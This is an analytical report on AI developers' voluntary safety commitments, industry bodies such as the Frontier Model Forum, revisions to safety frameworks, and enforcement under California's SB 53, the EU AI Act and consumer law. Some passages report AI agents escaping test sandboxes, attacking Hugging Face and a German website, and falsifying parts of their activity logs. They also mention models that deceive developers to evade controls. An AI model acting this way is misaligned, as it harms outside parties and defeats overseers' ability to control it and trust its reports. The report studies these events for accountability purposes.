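| Board | Representatives of the member companies | Equal numbers from companies and non-profits |
| Funding | Members' fees | Company contributions and philanthropy |
| Penalties in its published rules | None | None |
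| Publishes | Issue briefs and technical reports | Research, toolkits and recommendations |

The Forum is an industry body. According to its tax return for the year to June 2024, reproduced by Siviq, a website that carries non-profits' filings, each voting member can appoint one director. The return lists four of the five directors as independent, although all four worked for member companies. On an American tax form, "independent" roughly means that the organisation does not pay the directors or do business with them.

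The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 *Membership* page sets one demanding condition for joining. An applicant must show that its safety reviews can lead it to delay or suspend a model's release. This condition would be valuable if someone rechecked it every year, but the published criteria cover only admission. Once admitted, a member's clearest duties are to take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for its safety work for at least three years.

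The Forum is more useful for coordination. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their models, such as prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Every developer gains from such early warnings. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary and restricted to members. A year later, its *Progress Update* reported that members had shared such information and used it to improve their safeguards, but gave no figures. It is reasonable to keep a working method of attack secret, but secrecy prevents outsiders from telling whether a company shared its worst problem or only its mildest. The agreement also has no provision for reporting broken promises.

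The Partnership has better protection against company control. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* explains that directors approve the Partnership's overall strategy but do not decide what individual projects conclude, so a company should not be able to use its board seat to soften a report. The companies' main contributions are also not tied to particular projects. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) says that in 2025 the Partnership published a study of how developers document the effects of their models after release. The Partnership can apply modest pressure by publishing unwelcome findings, but it has no evident power to demand the underlying documents.

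Both organisations can turn away applicants, but neither has a published power to inspect a model, fine a member or delay a release. A developer could leave either one, losing some information or goodwill, and still sell its models as before.

### A new authority, and what it could withhold

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. OpenAI confirmed the work in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled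 inside the administration, and the current plan doesn't include it.

The authority might also define how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the plan. This would help with promises that are too vague to break. But the membership rules are undecided, and the first round of assessments is not expected to include Meta or many developers of open models. One sceptic who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another organisation.

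The model for the authority is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. Brokers obey FINRA largely because federal law requires most of them to belong to it, and those it expels generally cannot stay in business. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) argued that design choices would decide whether a FINRA-style body for AI worked. The most important choice may be what the authority can withhold. Without a law behind it, the authority could refuse to certify a developer, but that would matter only if insurers, large customers or government buyers insisted on the certificate. If they did, the authority would have something like ICANN's power over a registry, and it would matter a great deal whether anyone besides the companies had a vote on how to use that power.

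## How far have AI developers kept their promises?

AI developers have mostly kept the promises that required little of them, such as describing what their models can do. They have published much less evidence that they kept the more demanding ones. Four leading developers have retreated from the most demanding promise, which was to stop work on more powerful models if safety measures fell behind. They rewrote the promise instead of openly defying it, so a count of broken promises would leave out the most important change.

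### The White House commitments of 2023

The most thorough check of any set of AI promises is Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 White House commitments. They answered 30 yes-or-no questions about each of 16 companies, such as whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, using blog posts, technical reports and policies the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

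The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. The two extra months probably don't explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. Inflection's result supports this explanation, because it was a small developer that signed in July but scored only 37%, below the September average. The other six July signers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members averaged 74%, against 41% for the remaining ten companies. The main divide therefore seems to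 be between the large frontier developers and everyone else. That is mildly reassuring, because the large developers' models carry the most risk, but it doesn't show whether signing changed what any of them did.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Testing models by attacking them | 35% |
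| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The top score overstates how well the companies did, because half of them made no models that produce sound or images, and most of that half got full marks automatically. The other eight averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment.

Public reporting shows more clearly what companies find easy to disclose. All 16 companies had described their models' capabilities, which also helps market the models, but only five had published safety evaluations.

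The paper contains two average scores for the security of model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the detailed results. They differ only because the abstract counts Palantir, a data-analysis company, at zero and the table of scores counts it at 100%. The commitment ranks last either way, and ten or eleven of the companies earned nothing for it. A low score may mean less here than for other commitments, since describing defences in detail also helps thieves. But at least one company earned each of the three points available, so the others could presumably have disclosed more.

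The scores can also be too generous because they measure disclosure. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they all belonged to the same government-run consortium. In 2000, the FTC similarly found that more websites posted a privacy policy than had one that met its standard.

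### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company published a safety framework. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024, and each promised to publish one by the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) later assessed the frameworks of ten of the sixteen companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. All ten had published something by the end of the Paris summit, though xAI had published only a draft. The company promised a revised version within three months and took about six. The paper also assessed two companies outside the original sixteen, Nvidia and the coding start-up Magic.

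The six signers missing from that list are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai. More than two years after Seoul, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recorded no published framework from Mistral or Z.ai.

These two cases are about as close to plainly broken promises as any in the AI record. They are also accountability failures, because the Seoul commitments gave nobody the power to penalise a company that missed the deadline. Mistral may have written a framework that the public cannot see, because it signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies supply one to the EU's AI Office. That is only a partial excuse, since Mistral promised in Seoul to publish its framework.

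### What the frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the quality of twelve frameworks using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A later version of the paper discusses Anthropic's policy change of February 2026, but the passages it quotes from Anthropic's framework appear to come from the older policy.

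The scores look very low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. A fairer benchmark is what AI companies have already shown they can promise. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median.

AI developers have the most room to improve in governance, meaning who decides, who advises and who checks. The best governance provisions combined score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Banks have long had risk officers and internal auditors, so most AI developers cannot claim that nobody knows how to do this. That claim is more plausible for measuring risk and deciding how much is acceptable, where even the best provisions combined score only 28%.

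None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write and publish their own reports without interference.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the newest ratings in July 2026. Seven outside reviewers assigned the grades, based on evidence up to 3 June. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

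These grades reflect more than whether a company kept its word. Z.ai and Mistral both failed to keep the Seoul promise, but Z.ai got a slightly better grade because the reviewers credited it for having a dedicated safety team. The reviewers complained that the published frameworks contained few numerical thresholds and that OpenAI's leaders could overrule the company's own safety advisers. At xAI, they found nobody with clear authority to act when a model crossed a threshold.

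Mistral objected that the ratings penalise developers who release their models' weights. It told Axios that business customers can add whatever controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That may be a reason to have different safeguards for open models, but it does not explain why Mistral has no published framework, since Meta published one while it was releasing open models.

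### Breaking a promise and changing it

A company breaks a promise if it fails to do something its written commitment still requires, but not if it edits out the requirement first. Announcing the change at least gives critics a date and a stated reason, which they can challenge. If the company changes the text quietly, outsiders have to compare the old and new documents line by line to find out what was removed.

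Stelling and colleagues compared earlier and later versions of two companies' safety frameworks. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. It had also changed a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately into something it may do. Google DeepMind's second framework named three internal councils responsible for safety decisions, while its third referred only to an "appropriate governance function". The third also allowed the company to consider how little risk a model would add to what competitors had already released.

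Neither company clearly justified the changes. That does not prove either company's internal practice got worse, since a company can simplify its public documents while tightening its procedures. The Future of Life Institute also credited Google DeepMind's revision with covering new risks, including models that manipulate people and models used inside the company before release. But a reader who sees only the new version cannot tell what the old one promised.

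### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with "High" capability, one of the framework's danger thresholds, until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. In April 2025, OpenAI openly changed this policy, announcing that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

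OpenAI attached conditions to the clause. It would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism, as did a change that made testing for disinformation risks voluntary.

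The argument for the clause is that refusing a dangerous request achieves little if the same person can get an answer elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 40%. Most users who are determined to get help will switch to the rival. OpenAI would then carry the burden of strict safeguards while preventing little harm.

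In the same example, blocking 45% would satisfy the condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival. The condition on overall risk also becomes easier to meet as the rival gets worse, because a careless rival has already created most of the risk. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic also measured risk, or set their safeguards, partly by reference to other companies. They report the Frontier Model Forum's reply that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage. That is true, but a promise that lapses when a competitor behaves badly removes protection when the public most needs it.

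### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out a series of safety levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer, the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training".

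On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed that commitment. Anthropic (2026) published its reasons the same day:

- It could no longer tell clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
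- Governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of danger would persuade them to require the same safeguards of everyone, but it faced what it called "an anti-regulatory political climate".
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels by itself. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged the strictest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

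According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic says it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher levels loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It deserves some credit for not doing so, because few people would have noticed. It now separates the steps it plans to take regardless of its rivals from those it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes safety goals, which it describes as public targets "rather than being hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months, which outside experts must review in certain circumstances.

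The second reason complicates the idea that companies make promises to prevent laws. Anthropic says it wanted governments to act and gave up the promise partly because governments had not bound its rivals. The two explanations imply different motives, but under both, the promise weakens when legislation looks distant.

Critics feared that other companies would follow Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies more reason to loosen them. By July, the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause, though OpenAI revised its pledge well before Anthropic did and so cannot have been responding to it.

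People also disagree about whether Anthropic broke its commitments or withdrew them. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke them. Their view has force, because a promise to pause means little unless it holds when pausing hurts. But "withdrew" is more accurate, because Anthropic had always described the policy as open to revision. The old policy also allowed it to lower the required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, so the pledge was less unilateral than its reputation suggested.

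Anthropic's smaller change in May 2025 is harder to defend. Version 2.2 of its policy took effect on 14 May, according to the company's public list of versions. It narrowed the security standard for the third safety level, so that Anthropic no longer had to protect its model weights against sophisticated insiders, roughly staff with lasting access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic published a marked-up copy of the new text, so the change was public. But it came days before the old standard would have taken effect, because the company first applied the third level to a model later that month.

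### The November 2026 statement

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, led a public attack on Anthropic on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors and employees "even as it has quietly weakened its safety pledges". The signers conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

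*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the statement's organisers cited the dropped pause commitment and accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

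The many eminent signers show that distrust of Anthropic is broad, but their number adds no evidence about what the company did. They are right that Anthropic weakened its pause pledge, but it did not do so quietly. It announced the change, explained it at length and received national press coverage. Stelling and colleagues even cite it as an example of how to explain a revision. "Quietly" better describes what xAI did in August 2025. One of the signers, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI.

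The signers single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safety company, which is a fair reason to hold it to a higher standard. That doesn't mean its competitors are safer. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the best grade for its framework, but four months later the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and one of the seven reviewers, David Krueger, signed the statement. Mowshowitz (2026) reconciles the two judgements in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by saying that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

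### Is revision how a new field learns?

The companies' best reply is that nobody could have written a good safety framework in 2023. Language models were mostly chatbots then, but now they use computers and carry out long tasks by themselves. If companies could never revise their promises, they would make vaguer ones or none at all. The frameworks also provided for revision from the start. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for periodic updates among the features the published frameworks share.

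This is persuasive when a company has learned something about the risk or how to measure it. If a biology test turns out not to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, the company should replace it. Anthropic's first reason is of this kind. However, uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold is normally a reason for more caution. Anthropic itself treated it that way in May 2025, when it applied the third level's safeguards without being sure that the model needed them.

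Its other two reasons, which concern politics and competition, may well be true, but they don't show that the safeguards had become unnecessary, only that the promise had become harder to keep. It is also suspicious that all four companies weakened their promises. If they were only responding to what they had learned, some of them should have found that their conditions for pausing were too lax. The competitive pressure they all face explains the pattern at least as well as four separate discoveries would.

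### A test of timing

The timing of a change to a promise can help show whether a company learned something or wanted to escape the obligation. A promise starts to constrain a company when it requires something the company would not otherwise do, such as delaying a release or paying for better security. A company that changes a promise long before that point has given up less of it for convenience than one that does so with a finished model ready for release.

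| Change | Did the company explain it? | Before or after it would have constrained? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds its clause on rivals, April 2025 | Yes | Probably before, but any use would come after |
| Anthropic narrows a security standard, May 2025 | It published the marked-up text | At the last moment |
| xAI makes outside testing of safeguards optional, August 2025 | Not clearly | Unclear |
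| Google DeepMind allows comparison with competitors' risk, September 2025 | Not clearly | Unclear |
| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause, February 2026 | Yes, at length | Before, by its own account |

OpenAI's clause is worse than it first appears. Adding it did not lower any safeguard, but OpenAI would use it only after a competitor's release had made the existing safeguards harder to keep. Every use would therefore change the promise after it had started to constrain OpenAI.

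Anthropic says it restructured its policy before reaching the higher levels. If so, it passes the test, but outsiders have little way of checking. Anthropic had left those levels largely undefined, and it admits that it could not always tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. A developer also knows what it is training before anyone else does, so it may foresee a constraint months before the public could.

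Even when the dates are clear, a company can always pass the test by abandoning a promise early. A promise to pause matters only in the future, so withdrawing it early destroys all its value. Passing the test is a reason to think the company acted in good faith, but it leaves the public no better protected.

Companies could make their good faith easier to judge. A developer could promise that any weakening of its framework will apply only to models it starts training after the announcement. It could also publish what each revision removes and why, and say which thresholds its current models are close to. These steps would matter more where the law requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, because a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a new reason to weaken the promise first.

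## Does it matter when the law enforces a company's own promises?

A company can break the law by breaking its own published promise, even if it made the promise voluntarily. The FTC has used this principle against internet companies since 1998, and California has written a version of it into its frontier AI law. Legal enforcement made the most difference online when a promise was specific and a statute also set a minimum for companies that had promised nothing.

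### How privacy policies became enforceable

The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a policy the agency adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the customer's choice. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

In the first internet privacy case, in 1998, the FTC alleged that the web host GeoCities had passed on members' details after promising not to do so without permission. GeoCities settled without paying anything. In 2000 the FTC sued Toysmart, a failed online toy shop that was trying to sell a customer list it had promised never to share. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

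These outcomes were mild because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. It must first obtain an order, which usually lasts twenty years, and can seek fines only if the company violates it. Google accepted such an order in 2011 over its social network Buzz. A year later it paid $22.5 million for telling users of Apple's Safari browser that their default settings would block its tracking cookies, and then placing the cookies anyway. The FTC also accused Google of misrepresenting its compliance with the Network Advertising Initiative's code. The code had no fines of its own, but the 2011 order barred Google from making false claims about privacy programmes it belonged to.

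Facebook accepted a similar order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The fine was about 9% of its 2018 revenue, though two of the five commissioners thought the settlement was too weak. Violating an order can be expensive, but a company may profit from a broken promise for years before its first fine.

### A duty to promise something

From 2004, California's Online Privacy Protection Act required commercial websites that collected Californians' data to post a privacy policy and follow it. But the policy could still be vague. One that says a company "may share information with trusted partners" promises so little that the company can hardly break it.

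Privacy policies became nearly universal and very long. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an average American would need about 244 hours a year to read the policies of every site they visited. The ban on unfair practices covers some companies that promise little, but the FTC must then show a substantial injury that customers could not reasonably avoid. This is harder than comparing a company's promise with what it did.

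### Three mixed schemes

The US-EU Safe Harbor let American companies vouch for their own handling of European data and relied on the FTC's power to act against deception. Each company certified every year that it followed seven privacy principles, and nobody inspected it first. In 2008 Chris Connolly of the consultancy Galexia checked the official list and found 1,109 current members, of which only 348 met the basic requirements on enforcement and settling disputes. The FTC brought its first Safe Harbor cases in 2009, and most later cases were against companies that still claimed to be certified after their certification had lapsed. These false claims were easy to prove, but Europeans learned little from the cases about how companies treated their data.

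The EU's Court of Justice struck the scheme down in October 2015, mostly because American security agencies could get broad access to Europeans' communications and Europeans had no legal remedy. The case arose from a complaint about Facebook's data transfers that Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, made after Edward Snowden's disclosures. The court accepted that self-certification could work in principle if somebody effectively detected and punished violations. Connolly's count is therefore better evidence of companies breaking their promises than the judgment is.

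The industry programmes under COPPA, the children's privacy law, had statutory backing. The FTC approved the first in 2001 and could withdraw its approval. In 2021 it moved to do so for a programme run by the company Aristotle, after warning that Aristotle might not be monitoring its members properly, and Aristotle then left the scheme. This first case came only after twenty years, and New York's action against TRUSTe over its checks of children's sites suggests that Aristotle's was not the only weak programme.

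A weak COPPA programme did less damage than a weak privacy seal, however, because companies outside it still had to obey the law. In 2019 Google and YouTube paid $170 million to settle allegations that YouTube had collected children's data without parents' consent. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to a $275 million penalty in 2022. The FTC needed neither a consent order nor a broken promise to bring either case. COPPA's record supports having industry programmes apply a law, but gives little support for relying on the programmes alone.

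The EU's disinformation code moved from voluntary promises towards law. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla were among the first to sign it, in October 2018, and promised measures such as closing fake accounts and labelling political advertisements. In 2020 the European Commission found that they applied the code unevenly and that it lacked good measures of success. A longer version with 44 commitments followed in 2022. Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, left in May 2023.

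In July 2025 the code became part of the system for enforcing the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce certain risks to society. Auditors now check signatories against their commitments, and following the code counts in a platform's favour, so the remaining commitments are more serious than before. But the code is still voluntary, and companies could choose which commitments to accept, so legal force also gave them a reason to accept fewer. In January 2025, with the change approaching, Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos.

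Twitter, now called X, was still bound by the act after it left the code. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million over misleading "verified" badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles for researchers. None of these charges depended on X having signed the code.

### What the AI laws require

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations | Roughly the same companies | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations |
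| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure models and report serious incidents |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can seek or impose fines | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
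| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy in the AGORA database of AI laws. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessments, security and models used inside the company. The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks, but it excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

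This goes further than the FTC's power over deception. The attorney general can seek a fine for a company's first violation, without an earlier order and without showing that anyone relied on the framework. A developer that skipped a promised safety test would be liable even if no harm followed, a situation private lawsuits cannot address.

Skipped tests are hard to discover, so the law also protects employees who report dangers or violations. It covers only staff responsible for addressing the most serious risks. It protects their reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but not to an outside assessor such as METR.

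The law's main weakness is that it requires a company to explain how it sets its thresholds but sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. A company that weakens its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, so it could act under the new version for up to a month before the public sees it.

SB 53's penalties are also small. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Suppose a promised test would delay a model and cost its developer $200 million in sales. A single $1 million fine would not make the test worth running, but an EU fine could. For a developer with a $50 billion turnover, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, and even a 14% chance of paying it would outweigh the lost sales. SB 53 does not say how to count violations, so a court might find many in one episode, but it would need to find 200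 for the fines to match the lost sales.

New York's law, signed in December 2025, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that New York dropped a requirement for outside evaluation after fierce opposition, and that California's legislators added a similar requirement and then removed it. Illinois, the third state to legislate, kept its requirement. This matters outside Illinois because a company that pays for an audit there can hardly claim that an audit is impractical elsewhere. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they are based.

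The EU's code of practice adds detail to the AI Act. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it meets the act's requirements, while one that refuses must show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the act, as X still has to obey the Digital Services Act.

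There are good reasons for letting companies write the details. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and a dozen co-authors, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. It also says California should settle how detailed a company's framework must be, and therefore how vague the law allows it to be. One author has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the state agency that receives incident reports, so the report is informed but not detached.

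### An ambiguous promise and an unreported hack

SB 53 faced its first public test within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required, according to Fortune (2026). The model had reached the framework's "high" level for cybersecurity risk, which the Midas Project said should have triggered protections against a model that deceives people or sabotages research. OpenAI replied that these protections were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

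OpenAI may have meant this all along, and a company should be able to correct a badly written sentence. But if a company can settle an ambiguity in its own favour after a release, it keeps most of the freedom it had under a voluntary code. The attorney general has not announced a case under SB 53 over the accusation.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that SB 53 did not require the company to report the attack. The law mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, such as more than $1 billion in damage. The Assembly analysis shows that amendments had narrowed several categories to incidents that actually caused harm.

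One category requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes only evaluations designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour itself, a narrower exclusion than the one for safety evaluations described in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, and METR found that some agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. The state could therefore have argued that OpenAI had to report the attack, though it would also have had to show that greater risk.

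State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but now wants it strengthened, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

Otherwise, it is hard to tell how well the law works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the emergency office will not begin publishing yearly summaries until January 2027. The summaries will be anonymous, so readers may learn how many incidents companies reported but not which companies had them.

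### Older laws reach further

The most serious American enforcement action so far uses older laws. The first page of California Attorney General Rob Bonta's November suit over Hugging Face cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure, closely monitored environments while failing to follow its own internal policies. The FTC used much the same theory against GeoCities. No court has yet decided whether the allegation against OpenAI is true.

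California's unfair competition law allows penalties of only $2,500 per violation, far less than SB 53, but a company can commit many violations by repeating a misleading statement. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson under that law and a similar one on false advertising, for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. Older consumer laws may therefore threaten an AI developer more than SB 53 does, but only if the developer said something specific enough to be false.

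Even a state can have trouble getting evidence of whether a company kept its promises. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. According to the complaint, the company responded with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI may have had legal reasons for withholding more, but if a state with subpoena power cannot see the records, an auditor the company can dismiss will probably struggle too.

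Other officials have taken the same approach. Florida's June 2026 lawsuit over ChatGPT's safety includes claims of deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* adds that the FTC was reportedly preparing to expand an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

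### The planned EU investigations

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the summer's escapes, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026. The investigations could begin that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says only that it has asked both companies for information and is assessing the replies. Its questions included whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May.

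The companies have a serious defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. The exemption is meant to let laboratories experiment without treating every prototype as a product. Lawyers were already disputing the act's reach in October, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

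The Commission can answer that the act also requires providers of the riskiest models to assess dangers arising from their development, a duty that would mean little if it never covered work inside the company. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption may also not cover tests of a model already on sale. OpenAI said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, so the case may depend partly on which version of Sol it was testing.

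The act's exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this helps the Commission less than it seems to, because the phrase describes a planned trial outside the laboratory and OpenAI had not planned to let its agents out.

Providers' duties under the act began in August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine them took effect only on 2 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. The companies could therefore argue that the Commission cannot fine them for earlier conduct. An investigation could still establish whether their risk assessments were adequate and whether any failures continued after 2 August.

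### Attempts to override state law

In the United States, Congress could override the state laws before anyone enforces them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI regulation for ten years. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove that provision. Republican leaders then failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

President Trump turned to an executive order that December. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so this one created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would regulate AI lightly and override existing and future state rules. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts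 with a developer's contract with the federal government. The contract exception could matter as agencies buy more AI.

Supporters of an override worry that companies will face fifty different sets of rules. CSIS lends some support to this concern, finding that states disagree on definitions and on which companies to cover. But it also finds that the main proposals share the same core duties: to write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. A company could meet most of them with one document. An override that kept those duties and added a federal enforcer might strengthen them. One that removed them without a replacement would put developers' frameworks back in the position of a privacy policy in 1998, enforceable only under the law against deception.

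### What a stock market listing adds

Since Anthropic listed on the stock market, securities law can apply to its promises. An investor who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material falsehood in the prospectus without proving that the company intended to deceive. For a later statement, an investor generally has to prove that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

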